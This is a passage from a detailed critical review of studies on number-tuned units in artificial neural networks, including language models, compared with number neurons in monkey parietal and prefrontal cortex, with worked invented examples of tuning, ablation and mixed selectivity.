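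Some of those 1,055 units may be tuned to one or thirty. The response of a neuron with a bell-shaped curve centred on one item would also only fall over this range, so the data cannot show whether these units are tuned or monotonic. If all 1,243 units were monotonic, they would make up 3.3 percent of the layer and the peaked units 6.3 percent. Peaked units would still outnumber monotonic ones, but by less than two to one instead of about eighteen to one. The ratio could be lower still, because a falling unit whose measured response to one item is slightly too low would be counted among the 826 units that prefer two.

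A rank correlation would have been a better test than a straight-line fit. It depends only on the order of the responses, so it is −1 for every falling curve in the table, however sharply the curve bends. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted both a monotonic and a peaked model to the brain-scan signal at each location. They classed a location as monotonic only if the monotonic model better predicted data not used for fitting.

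Extending the range to zero also helps distinguish peaked units from monotonic ones. A unit tuned to one item should respond less to a blank display than to a single dot, while a unit whose response falls as the number of items rises should respond most to the blank. When Nasr and Nieder tested their trained network with displays of 0 to 30 items, 23.1 percent of the selective units preferred zero. Many of the units that seemed to prefer one item in the 2019 study might therefore have preferred a blank display if the study had included one.

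In their main test, with zero to four items, Nasr and Nieder also found that a straight line fitted the responses of the zero-preferring units better on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one. They took this as a sign of logarithmic tuning to zero, but we would equally expect this result from units that simply respond less as dots are added.

### Removing the monotonic units

Nasr and colleagues anticipated the objection that peaked units depend on monotonic ones, so they set the responses of all the units they had classed as monotonic to zero and reran the analyses. The proportion of tuned units, the distribution of their preferences and their average tuning curves were "qualitatively unchanged". Accuracy on the number-matching task fell from 81 to 77 percent. The researchers expected a small drop because some of the removed units had provided input to the matching network.

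This is good evidence that the peaked units do not depend on the particular units removed, but few units were removed. By the study's rule, monotonic units made up 2.3 percent of layer 11, 0.9 percent of layer 12 and 0.5 percent of layer 13, the last feature layer. Signals in this network travel only forward, so we learn little from silencing units in the last layer about where the tuning of other units in that layer comes from. The informative part of the test is the removal of about 1,200 units from layers 11 and 12, or 1.6 percent of the units there.

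Many monotonic units would have stayed in the network. A unit whose response falls as 1/n would have stayed because of the shape of its response curve. So would a unit whose response rises steadily with number but also depends on dot size, because it fails the ANOVA rule and the study looked for monotonic units only among those that passed. Such a unit could still contribute to a peaked response in the next layer, especially if other inputs cancelled its sensitivity to size. The five convolutional layers before layer 11 also kept all their units.

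A stricter test would remove every unit in the earlier layers whose average response consistently rises or falls with number, whether or not it passes the ANOVA, and compare the result with removing equally many units at random. If the peaks survived both removals equally well, the claim that they do not depend on monotonic units would be much stronger.

### How falling and rising units can add up to a peak

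A group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) reached a different conclusion about where the peaked units come from. They presented the work in a 2020 conference abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues), and published it in 2021 as *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim and colleagues).

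The group randomly shuffled the filter weights in each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. Shuffling keeps every weight's value but destroys the arrangement that training had produced. They showed the network images of 1 to 30 dots from three stimulus sets that controlled for dot size, density and area. They applied the same ANOVA rule as the 2019 study, with a cutoff of 0.01 for all three tests.

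In the last convolutional layer, 9.58 percent of the units were selective, close to the 9.6 percent in the trained network of 2019. Their tuning curves widened in proportion to the preferred number. A classifier trained on these units' responses could judge which of two images had more dots. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) adds that the network could do this even when total area or dot size pointed to the wrong answer.

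The group proposed that the peaks come from monotonic units in earlier layers. A unit in a later layer adds up many inputs, some of which decrease as number increases and some of which increase. In a simulation, the group combined decreasing and increasing curves with random weights and obtained units tuned to every number they tested. Units with strong decreasing inputs and weak increasing ones peaked at small numbers.

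In an invented example, a later unit receives two inputs. One rises with the logarithm of the number of dots, and so levels off, while the other falls in a straight line. The rising input always has a weight of 3, but the weight of the falling input varies.

| | 1 dot | 2 dots | 4 dots | 8 dots | 16 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising input, R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Falling input, F | 15 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
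| 3R + 2F | 30 | **31** | 30 | 25 | 12 |
| 3R + F | 15 | 17 | **18** | 17 | 12 |
| 3R + ½F | 7.5 | 10 | 12 | **13** | 12 |

R gains as much from one dot to two as from eight to sixteen, while F loses little at first and much more later. The sum therefore rises as long as the gain in R outweighs the loss in F, and then falls. If a is the weight on R and b the weight on F, the sum peaks at about 1.44 · a/b dots, so a heavier weight on F moves the peak to a smaller number.

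The peaks in the table are shallow, but a unit in a network can have a threshold and output zero when the sum is below it. With a threshold of 15, the unit computing 3R + F has outputs of 0, 2, 3, 2 and 0, with a clear peak at four dots.

A peak requires a bend in one of the inputs, because two straight lines add up to another straight line, which is highest at one end. The direction of the bend also matters. If the falling input drops steeply and then levels off, as 1/n does, adding it to R with positive weights can produce a valley instead of a peak. Negative weights turn that valley into a peak, and random weights are negative about half the time.

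If both weights in the example are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, though, only about one unit in ten peaks in the middle of the range, at two, four or eight dots. The others respond most to one or sixteen. The exact share depends on how strongly the inputs respond, but the pattern matches what researchers have found in untrained networks. Nasr and Nieder report that preferences in their untrained network clustered at the ends of the range, as in the KAIST study, with 32.6 percent of the selective units preferring zero. They describe this as "a bias toward monotonic units". That is a looser standard than the 2019 rule, which did not count a unit as monotonic just because it preferred an end of the range.

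Jang and colleagues also checked the weights in the shuffled AlexNet and found, as they had predicted, that units tuned to small numbers received strong input from falling units, and units tuned to large numbers received strong input from rising units. But the same pattern would appear if the later units had no real peaks, because falling units that noise had sorted into the groups for two or four would also have mostly falling inputs. Weakening the falling inputs to units that prefer middle numbers would be a more convincing test. If the proposed mechanism is right, those units' peaks should shift towards larger numbers on new images.

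The KAIST account and the 2019 removal test do not necessarily conflict, because Nasr and colleagues may have left the monotonic inputs in place. If the account is correct, asking whether a network uses peaked or monotonic units is also misleading, since the network would compute the peaked responses from the monotonic ones.

### What an untrained network can show

Units in the shuffled AlexNet, like those in the other untrained networks, can pass the selection rule without training. This rules out the strong version of the 2019 explanation, in which number detectors arise because the network learns to see objects. Training could still affect how clearly the units are tuned.

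Even an untrained network has structure. The shuffled AlexNet still has the small filters applied across the whole image, shared weights and non-negative outputs that its designers chose. It also keeps the spread of the trained weights, which can matter. In a companion abstract on units that respond to faces, members of the same group found that the number of such units dropped abruptly when they reduced the spread of the weights to 52 percent of that in the trained network. The trained spread seems less important for number selectivity, because Zhang and Wu also found selective units in an untrained network whose weights did not come from a trained one.

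It is not known whether brains produce number neurons in the same way. Jang and colleagues suggest that random variation in the connections between stages of the visual system may be enough to produce them early in development. The monotonic signals in early visual areas fit this idea, since they would supply the rising inputs. Falling inputs could come from neurons that fire more as number increases and inhibit their targets. But a layered system could produce peaked responses in several ways, and similar final tuning curves do not show which one it used. To test the idea in an animal, researchers would have to find the inputs to number neurons and check whether changing the balance between rising and falling inputs shifts the neurons' preferred numbers.

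### Number neurons in language models

The same problem has come up in research on large language models, where a neuron is a unit in one of the model's layers and the stimulus is a written number instead of a set of dots. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 openly available models from five developers, with sizes from 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

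The researchers gave each model the sentence "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40, and recorded its neurons' responses. All 17 models had neurons whose responses depended strongly on the size of the number. For the best neuron in each model, the correlation between response and number was between 0.68 and 0.98 on numbers the researchers had not used to select that neuron.

They first ranked the neurons by how well their responses correlated with number, and looked at the top 30 in each model. None of these were peaked, because a linear correlation is strong only for responses that keep rising or keep falling. If a neuron's response rises from 1 to 20 and falls in mirror image from 21 to 40, its correlation with number is exactly zero, even though the response depends only on number.

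Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by how well a quadratic curve, a + bn + cn², predicted their responses to numbers left out of the fit. A quadratic can be a straight line, a hill or a valley, so this ranking does not exclude peaked neurons. They classed a neuron as bell-shaped if the curve was a hill with its top between 5 and 36 and its r² exceeded that of a straight line by more than 0.15.

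With this method, peaked neurons appeared in every model, with hundreds to thousands among all the neurons that responded strongly to number. Their share of the top 30 was 43 percent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 40 percent in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but zero in five of the seven Qwen models and the larger of the two Gemma models.

The quadratic rule is biased in the opposite direction from the 2019 rule. A neuron whose response is 1 − 1/√n keeps rising from 1 to 40 but levels off, and a quadratic can follow that shape only by turning downwards near the end. Over these 40 numbers, a straight line has an r² of 0.60, while the best quadratic has an r² of 0.82 and peaks at 29. The rule would therefore count this neuron as bell-shaped, even though its response never peaks. A response that rises with the logarithm of n would narrowly avoid this misclassification,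 because the quadratic improves its r² by only 0.12.

Some of the bell-shaped neurons in the audit may merely level off, though not all do. Wu and colleagues plot one in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that peaks near 18. They acknowledge that the exact share of peaked neurons depends on their cutoffs. One could exclude neurons that merely level off by requiring a clearly lower response to the largest numbers than at the peak, measured on new sentences.

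Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect monotonic coding. Suppose a model represents each number n as a single value φ(n) between 0 and 1, with the same amount of noise everywhere. Two neighbouring numbers are easier to tell apart where φ rises steeply, so the model should make φ steepest for the numbers it meets most often. The best slope turns out to be proportional to the frequency p(n):

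φ′(n) ∝ p(n)

If numbers occur in text with a frequency of roughly 1/n, φ(n) grows with the logarithm of n, which gives the compressed scale of the Weber–Fechner law. But this result depends on the assumption that a single value represents number. A single value that rose and then fell would be the same for two different numbers, so the assumption rules out a peaked code. A group of neurons with different peaks avoids this ambiguity. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the result as a prediction about the best overall scale, not a description of single neurons.

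A peaked neuron in a language model might respond to the symbol "17" and a few similar symbols rather than to the quantity. To check this, the researchers compared each bell-shaped neuron's curve for digits with its curve for number words, such as "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, and 73 to 83 percent of the bell-shaped neurons had a correlation above 0.5. In the Qwen models, the average ranged from 0.01 to 0.64.

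These correlations should be compared with those of randomly chosen neurons, which were already 0.30 to 0.51 between the two formats in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. The bell-shaped neurons had much higher correlations than that in the Phi models, but only modestly higher ones in the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. At least some of them therefore respond to something that digits and words have in common. That could be quantity or knowledge about how both kinds of symbol are used in text. Wu and colleagues suggest that tests with non-symbolic stimuli would better separate the two.

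## Whether the tuned units do any work

A unit can respond to number without contributing to anything the network does. To find out whether number-selective units matter, researchers must test whether their responses carry enough information to judge number, whether the network relies on that information, and whether the units still matter once the network has learned a number task. The 2019 study provides evidence only on the first of these questions.

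### Reading number from the units

Nasr and colleagues gave the object-recognition network a version of the monkeys' matching task. They showed it two dot images and passed the responses of its 3,601 selective units to a small added network, which had to decide whether the images had the same number of dots. They trained only the added network, using 4,800 images. In pairs that did not match, the second image had 0.4, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.6 times as many dots as the first.

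The added network was right 81 percent of the time on new images. The study puts chance at 50 percent, which implies that half the pairs matched. If all five ratios, including 1, had been equally common, always answering "different" would have scored 80 percent. With half the pairs matching and the four non-matching ratios equally common, a system that detected only the two largest differences and called every other pair a match would score 75 percent.

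A trained readout shows only that the information is available, so this performance doesn't establish Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the selective units "underlay" it. The added network received 7,202 values for each pair of images and passed them to 16 units, so its first layer had more than 115,000 weights, which training adjusted until some combination gave mostly correct answers. The pixels of a dot image also contain the number of dots, and Zhang and Wu's number-trained network learned to extract it, but the pixels are not number detectors.

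Showing that the selective units support number judgments better than other units would require training the same added network on 3,601 units drawn at random from the last layer, and again on 3,601 units that failed the selection test. If those groups also reached 81 percent, passing the test would make no difference to how well a unit supports number judgments, but if they reached only 60 percent, the selective units would carry more usable information than the others. The groups would need similar overall activity, because having many silent units would lower a group's accuracy regardless of selectivity. The 2019 study reports no such comparison.

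Other work suggests that number can be decoded fairly well from unselected units. The classifier of Cho and colleagues decoded number from all the units in a layer, most of which had failed the selection test. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks*, used the 1,000 output units of AlexNet, one for each object category. For photographs with one to seven labelled objects, the average activity of these units rose with the number of objects. They selected units whose activity rose or fell with number and trained a simple network to decode the number from them, so the decoding did not require peaked tuning. However, photographs with more objects are also more cluttered. In artificial images with roughly constant total area, activity rose with number even when the "objects" were patches of noise.

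Kondapaneni and Perona (2024), in *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, point out that earlier studies trained and tested their classifiers on the same task and the same kind of images. They trained their own network without number labels. It learned to identify whether an action had added an object, removed one or shaken the objects into new positions, given images from before and after the action. No training image had more than three objects.

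The network reduced each image to two values, which placed new images of up to thirty objects along a line, almost in order of number. Kondapaneni and Perona could therefore tell which of two images had more objects by comparing their positions on the line, without training another classifier. Because this comparison involved no learning, it cannot explain why the order extends from three objects to thirty. The network's training still concerned quantity, though, since adding an object means more and removing one means fewer.

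Kondapaneni and Perona's result also weakens another argument for the tuned units. The matching network of Nasr and colleagues made more errors when the two numbers were close, and more errors at a given distance when both numbers were large. Animals and people show the same effects, and Nasr and colleagues took them as further evidence that the tuned units are relevant to performance. But close numbers were also harder to compare in Kondapaneni and Perona's network, much as they are for people, even though the comparison used a single value that rises with number. These effects show that the number signal is imprecise, but not that it comes from peaked units.

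### Responses on error trials

When the matching network made a mistake, the selective units' average response to their preferred numerosity was 91 percent of its level on correct trials (p = 0.019). The response also fell in Nieder and Merten's monkeys, to 71.4 percent, but the network's drop is weaker evidence. The matching network received information only from these units, so its mistakes had to come from their responses or from how it weighted them, and some difference between correct and error trials was likely. The neurons recorded in a monkey are a tiny sample of those that could influence its choice, and they could easily have had no relation to its mistakes.

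The drop in response on error trials also has a different cause in the network. Its units have no trial-to-trial noise, so the drop means that some images of ten dots, for example, excite the units preferring ten less than other images of ten dots do. A monkey, however, can judge the same image correctly on one trial and wrongly on the next.

### Silencing the units that prefer zero

Researchers can test whether particular units matter by silencing them and measuring what gets worse, a method called ablation. Nasr and Nieder used it in their 2021 study of displays with zero to four dots. They first repeated the matching task, and accuracy was 80 percent overall and 96.6 percent on trials involving a blank display. They then trained a second classifier to name the number of dots from the selective units' responses. It was right 84.6 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 20 percent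 of the time.

While testing this classifier, they silenced all the units that preferred zero, a fifth of the 3,939 selective units, by setting their responses to 0. The classifier became significantly worse at recognising blank displays (p < 0.0001). As a control, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen units that preferred one to four dots. This did not affect recognition of blank displays, but it impaired recognition of the other numbers. Silencing all the units that preferred a particular number from one to four also impaired recognition of that number.

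The control rules out the possibility that losing any 800 units would have the same effect. But the experiment tests only the classifier, which had learned to rely on the zero-preferring units and was not retrained after the researchers removed them. If other units in the network carry the same information, a retrained classifier might recover completely.

Setting responses to 0 also affects the two groups of units unequally, as two invented units show.

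| | 0 dots | 1 dot | 2 dots | 3 dots | 4 dots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit preferring 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Unit preferring 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

For a blank display, silencing changes the first unit's response by 10 but the second's by only 1. The control units are nearly silent for blank displays, so removing them can hardly affect how the classifier judges those displays. A fairer method is to replace each unit's response with its average over all displays, which removes the unit's information about the display without favouring either group. In the example, this changes each unit's response to a blank display by 5.

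Neither ablation nor readout shows what the selective units do for the network's own task, naming objects. All the units in the last layer feed into that task. One could silence the selective units and compare the loss in object recognition with the loss from silencing equally many other units. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 study reports this comparison. Even a large loss would not show that the network uses number, since a unit that responds to number may also respond to shapes or textures that help identify objects.

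### What happens when a network learns number

Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, trained an object-recognition network on number and tracked how its selective units changed. They adapted the network from CORnet-S, a model designed to resemble the visual system. Its four layers are named after the brain areas V1, V2, V3 and IPS (the intraparietal sulcus, the fold in the parietal lobe that contains VIP). Recurrent connections let units within a layer influence one another.

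The network had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. Mistry and colleagues then trained it to name the number of dots, from one to nine, using 36,000 images in eight conditions that varied dot size, total area and spatial extent. On new images its accuracy was 13.1 percent before this training, close to the 11 percent expected from guessing. It rose to 77.0 percent after one pass through the training images, 97.5 percent after five and 99.6 percent after fifty.

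Before number training, about 6 percent of the units in the IPS layer responded to number without a significant effect of condition. When condition was ignored, 97 percent responded to number. After training, 2.9 percent of the initially selective units kept the same preferred numerosity, 17 percent had switched to another number, and 80 percent were no longer selective.

Much of this loss reflects the strictness of the test. Under the looser definition, which allows effects of condition, essentially no units stopped responding to number, but 86 percent switched their preference and only 13.6 percent kept it. If the units had received new preferences at random, spread evenly over nine numbers, about 11 percent would have kept the old one. Among the units that stayed selective under the strict definition, about 15 percent (2.9 out of 19.9) kept their preference. A unit's preference before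 training is therefore almost useless for predicting its preference afterwards.

Mistry and colleagues next disconnected units in the IPS layer from the output, including the "persistent" units, which had kept both their selectivity and their preference. Accuracy was 99.7 percent without the persistent units and fell to 25 percent when only they were connected. The researchers concluded that units that become selective before number training "do not form an essential foundation for numerical cognition".

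The ablation alone is weak support for this because there are few persistent units. The layer has roughly 25,000 units. About 1,500 were selective before training, and about 45 of those persisted. A network with 99.6 percent accuracy would probably stay accurate after losing any 45 units, and few sets of 45 could do the task alone. The researchers also removed the units that persisted under the looser definition, about 3,300 by the same arithmetic, and accuracy again did not fall. This result is more informative, but the study does not compare either removal with removing a random group of the same size.

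The results also do not show whether the early selective units help the network to learn. These units could provide a useful starting point and then change their preferences during training. One test would be to silence them before number training and see whether the network learns more slowly than when equally many other units are silenced. Since preferences might drift even without number training, it would also help to continue training a copy of the network on objects for the same length of time.

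After training, the network judged number accurately even though 86 percent of the units in its IPS layer responded to both number and condition, so accurate judgments don't depend on a layer full of units selective for number alone. During the first ten passes through the images, accuracy rose with the share of units that had acquired new preferences, but only when that share included units that also responded to condition.

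### The overlay on monkey data

Mistry and colleagues reported that tuning curves in the IPS layer resembled those of monkey parietal neurons only after the network was trained on number. Nasr and colleagues had found "virtually identical" tuning in a network with no number training at all. The two studies used different networks and brain areas, and they also scaled their curves differently.

Mistry and colleagues averaged the responses of all units with the same preferred numerosity and divided each curve by its maximum. They then averaged the nine curves by distance from the preferred numerosity, up to four items away, and plotted the result over the monkey data. Dividing by the maximum keeps a unit's baseline, whereas the min–max normalisation of the 2019 study removes it. The following invented unit looks almost flat with the first method and sharply tuned with the second.

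| Distance from preferred numerosity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 10 | 9 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Divided by the maximum | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Min–max normalised | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |

According to Mistry and colleagues, the monkey neurons' firing falls to about 25 percent of its peak at a distance of three. The invented unit matches that figure after min–max normalisation but is far from it after division by the maximum. If the parietal curve was rescaled to 0–100 like Nieder and Merten's prefrontal curves, the overlay compares monkey curves without a baseline to network curves with one. Part of the apparent mismatch before training would then come from the scaling.

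Two measures that do not depend on scaling confirm that training sharpened the tuning. In the IPS layer, the consistency with which a unit ranks the nine numbers across the eight conditions rose from 0.34 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Units also responded more to an image of their preferred number than to an image of another number 73 percent of the time, up from 33 percent before training. The 33 percent figure is below half probably because many responses were exactly zero, and ties did not count.

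The overlay is harder to interpret because its parietal curve comes from Viswanathan and Nieder, whose monkeys had never learned to judge number. These monkeys correspond to the network before number training, but the overlay matches them to the network after it. If this kind of tuning required training on number, they should have lacked it, unless everyday experience or evolution had provided something equivalent. The monkeys also saw a different range, only one to five dots, so at a distance of four their curve includes only neurons preferring one or five, while the network's includes units with every preference.

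### Inactivating number areas in monkeys

Viswanathan and Nieder wrote in 2013 that error trials and an inactivation experiment had shown that tuned neurons are relevant to behaviour. In that experiment, monkeys kept track of their own movements. A later experiment on the parietal areas where researchers had recorded responses to dot displays showed no special role for those areas in judging number.

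In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017) injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses firing, into VIP or the neighbouring lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of two monkeys. On other days they injected only salt water. The monkeys chose between two groups of dots by looking at one of them. In the number task, the correct group had more red dots, for example 11 red and 5 blue rather than 5 red and 11 blue. In the colour task, each group was a single colour, and the redder group was correct. If either area were specialised for number, the drug should have impaired the number task more than the colour task.

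Inactivating VIP slowed the monkeys' responses to dots on the side opposite the injection equally in both tasks, but did not change their accuracy. Inactivating LIP made them slower and less accurate in both tasks. Late in the sessions, their accuracy on the affected side was 81 percent, compared with 86 percent after salt water injections. Performance seemed to drop slightly more in the colour task than in the number task, but this difference appeared only in a follow-up analysis.

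The experiment had enough sessions to detect a moderate effect. For VIP, given the variation between sessions, a number-specific loss of more than about four percentage points is unlikely on the late trials, where the drug's effects were strongest, though a smaller loss remains possible. DeWind and colleagues acknowledge that because they had no third task that the drug left intact, they cannot tell whether the drug disturbed attention, decisions or eye movements.

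The brain may also compensate for the loss of an area. When Jeurissen and colleagues silenced a parietal area in monkeys making perceptual decisions, the resulting bias faded over 30 minutes and over later experiments. Such fast compensation does not fit well with the results of DeWind and colleagues, whose effects grew stronger in the second half of a session. But they injected each monkey repeatedly and in only one hemisphere, so slower compensation or help from the other hemisphere could have hidden a deficit.

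Muscimol also silences every neuron it reaches. In Viswanathan and Nieder's untrained monkeys, only 10 percent of VIP neurons met the full selection rule, so an injection there would mostly silence other neurons. A number-specific deficit would therefore not have shown that silencing the tuned neurons caused it, and the lack of such a deficit does not show that those neurons do nothing. The task also may not need tuned neurons, because choosing the group with more red dots requires only a comparison, which neurons whose responses rise with number could support. The monkeys performing it also relied partly on area. In the VIP sessions, they were right 88 percent of the time when the group with more red dots also tended to have more red area, but 78 percent when the areas were equal.

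Studies in people have the same problem of specificity. DeWind and colleagues cite experiments in which magnetic stimulation over the parietal lobe disturbed judgments of line length as well as number.

Recent recordings link VIP more closely to number. Seidler and colleagues showed monkeys a number and had them make that many hand movements. They used the activity of VIP neurons during planning to decode how many movements a monkey intended to make, and the decoded number reflected the monkeys' systematic over- and underestimates. This is more specific than a weaker response on error trials because the activity is related to the direction of the mistake. The evidence is still correlational because the recordings involved no intervention in the brain, and VIP could be receiving the result of a decision made elsewhere.

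## Why prefrontal neurons are a difficult target for a visual network

Object-recognition networks are models of the ventral visual pathway, the chain of brain areas that turns an image into recognised objects. The lateral prefrontal cortex lies beyond that pathway and receives signals that other areas have already processed. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* lists attention, decision-making and working memory among the functions this area contributes to. A network that names the object in a photograph has no memory of the previous photograph and no changing rule to follow.

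### Inherited and computed responses

A tuning curve does not show where the tuning arose. If a parietal neuron tuned to six dots strongly drives a prefrontal neuron, the prefrontal neuron will have much the same tuning curve even if it only passes the signal on. Consistent with this possibility, the number signal appears earlier in parietal area VIP than in prefrontal cortex. A network unit with a similar curve may therefore match tuning that prefrontal cortex inherits rather than computes.

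Recordings with numerals suggest more clearly what prefrontal cortex adds. Diester and Nieder trained monkeys for months to match the numerals 1 to 4 to the corresponding numbers of dots. Of 692 prefrontal neurons, 157 (23 percent) then had similar tuning curves for dots and numerals, compared with 8 of 437 (2 percent) in the intraparietal sulcus. The similarity weakened when the monkeys matched a numeral to the wrong number of dots.

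The numeral 4 doesn't look like four dots, so prefrontal neurons that respond to both must reflect a learned association. An object-recognition network has had no training that would link the two. But if an experimenter shows only dots, a prefrontal neuron that has learned the association can have the same tuning curve as a neuron or unit that responds only to dots.

### Tuning that changes during the trial

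Each unit in a feedforward network, where signals travel only from input to output, gives one response per image. A neuron's firing changes over time, so the experimenter has to choose when to count spikes. The 2019 comparison used neural curves from the sample period, when the dots were visible. In Diester and Nieder's recordings, 33 percent of prefrontal neurons were selective for the number of dots during the sample period, but 43 percent were during the delay, after the dots had disappeared.

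The choice of task period matters more in Seidler and colleagues' recordings from VIP during the hand-movement task. Only 8.5 percent of neurons were selective for number alone while the number was on the screen, compared with 34.4 percent while the monkeys planned their movements. A network in which 9.6 percent of units are selective would seem close to the first figure but far from the second.

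Seidler and colleagues also computed each neuron's tuning curve from the part of the planning period in which that neuron was selective, a choice that doesn't arise for a feedforward unit because its response has no time course. Choosing the window this way can make tuning look sharper than a fixed window would, although a split-half check confirmed that the curves and preferred numbers were reliable.

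The pattern of activity that represents a number can also change. Seidler and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the number from the activity of selective neurons, recorded while the monkeys saw it. The classifier was right on 47 percent of new trials from the same period but only 32 percent during planning, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The neurons therefore still carried information about the number during planning, but partly in a different pattern.

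### From two numbers to one decision

Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, recorded prefrontal activity throughout a number comparison task. Two monkeys saw two displays separated by a delay, each with 1, 3 or 9 dots, and judged whether the numbers were the same. After another delay, a coloured square appeared. If it was red, they had to release a bar if the numbers differed. If it was blue, they had to release it if the numbers were the same. The monkeys could therefore make the decision before the square appeared, but could not plan the movement until they saw it.

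The researchers recorded 691 neurons and measured how much of each neuron's variation in firing depended on the first number, the second number and the decision. Classifiers could read each number mainly while its dots were on the screen. Towards the end of the second display, they could read the decision with almost 100 percent accuracy. They could not read the movement, as expected, because the analysis ended 0.2 seconds after the coloured square appeared. The data therefore show the change from representing numbers to representing a decision, but not the later step from decision to action.

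Of the 691 neurons, 147 were selective for at least one of the two numbers and 117 for the decision. Most of the decision neurons (68) were selective for nothing else. The other 49 must also have been selective for number, since almost no neurons were selective for the remaining factors. About a third of the number-selective neurons were therefore also selective for the decision.

Even a neuron's preferred number could depend on the stage of the trial. Of the 51 neurons selective for both the first and the second number, 31 preferred the same number both times and 20 switched. About 17 would have kept their preference by chance, so the preferences were fairly stable, and noise may explain some of the switches. But a classifier trained on the whole population's responses to the first number could not decode the second, and one trained on the second could not decode the first. The population's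 activity depended on a number's place in the sequence as well as on the number.

In the 2019 matching task, an added network received the two images through separate inputs and compared them, so the object-recognition network did not have to represent their order or make the decision. In the monkeys, neurons in one small region of cortex encoded the numbers, their order and the decision.

### Mixed selectivity

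A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables, such as a number and a decision. The mixture is linear if the variables' effects add up, and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on another. Nonlinear mixtures can make a decision much easier to read out.

Suppose each display in a matching task has either few or many dots. Neuron A fires if the first display has many dots, neuron B fires if the second does, and neuron C fires only if both do.

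| First display, second display | A | B | C | 1 − A − B + 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, few | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Many, few | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Few, many | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Many, many | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is 1 when the numbers match and 0 when they differ. No weighted sum of A and B can separate these two cases. If their weights are a and b, the sum is 0 and a + b on the two matching trials, and a and b on the two non-matching trials. Each pair totals a + b, so the sum cannot be higher on both matching trials than on both non-matching ones. If a researcher discards neuron C because it does not respond to one number alone, the remaining neurons seem unable to support a simple readout of the decision.

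Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, made this argument with prefrontal recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. After removing individual neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task, they could still decode that aspect from the population. The neurons' diverse nonlinear mixtures of selectivity also made the population's activity high-dimensional, meaning that a readout could draw on many independent patterns. The dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

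About 98 of the neurons Viswanathan and colleagues recorded respond to number alone. Selecting only these would exclude all 117 that encode the decision. The selection rule in the 2019 comparison is less strict, because it tests only for effects of number and stimulus set. A neuron that also responds to the decision a second later can pass, but its tuning curve doesn't show that response.

Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixtures are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, though more in prefrontal cortex. Neurons selective for number alone can also be the most useful for decoding number. In VIP, Seidler and colleagues decoded the planned number much more accurately from number-selective neurons than from the rest. It is reasonable to look for number in the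 selective neurons, but they don't represent well what the region as a whole does.

Mixed selectivity is not strong evidence that a network matches prefrontal cortex either, because random connections can produce it, as they can number tuning. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9 percent of the 1,000 units in a reservoir network, whose internal connections are random and fixed, showed mixed selectivity. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that models with random connections explain only part of the mixed selectivity in prefrontal recordings. A useful comparison therefore has to measure how much mixed selectivity there is and what form it takes.

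### Recurrent networks compared with prefrontal recordings

A recurrent network's activity unfolds over time, so it can retain an input and build up a decision. This makes it a more natural model of prefrontal cortex than an object-recognition network.

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known comparison of this kind. Two monkeys watched moving red and green dots and reported either their main direction or their main colour, depending on a cue. The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 recordings that each combined the spikes of several neurons.

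They treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a space with one axis per recording and followed its path through the trial. They then trained a recurrent network on a similar task, specifying only the correct answer at the end. Its activity reproduced four features of the monkeys' data:

- As evidence accumulated, activity moved gradually along a "choice" direction.
- Motion and colour pushed activity in other directions, further when the evidence was stronger.
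- These directions stayed nearly the same whichever feature mattered, and the irrelevant feature still had a large effect.
- Activity occupied different regions of the space in the motion and colour tasks.

In one clear mismatch, the motion and colour signals faded in the monkeys before the dots disappeared but persisted in the network. In one monkey, the colour signal did not clearly fit the proposed mechanism either. Part of the third match was built in, because the researchers gave the network motion and colour inputs whose strength did not depend on the task.

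Mante and colleagues judged the match between network and monkeys qualitatively. They could also have calculated how much of the variance in the monkeys' population paths the network explained. They had a good benchmark for this, since the paths from one half of the trials explained 94 percent of the variance in the other half.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later fitted models directly to the same recordings. In simplified form, their models follow the rule

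x(t + 1) = A · x(t) + B · u(t)

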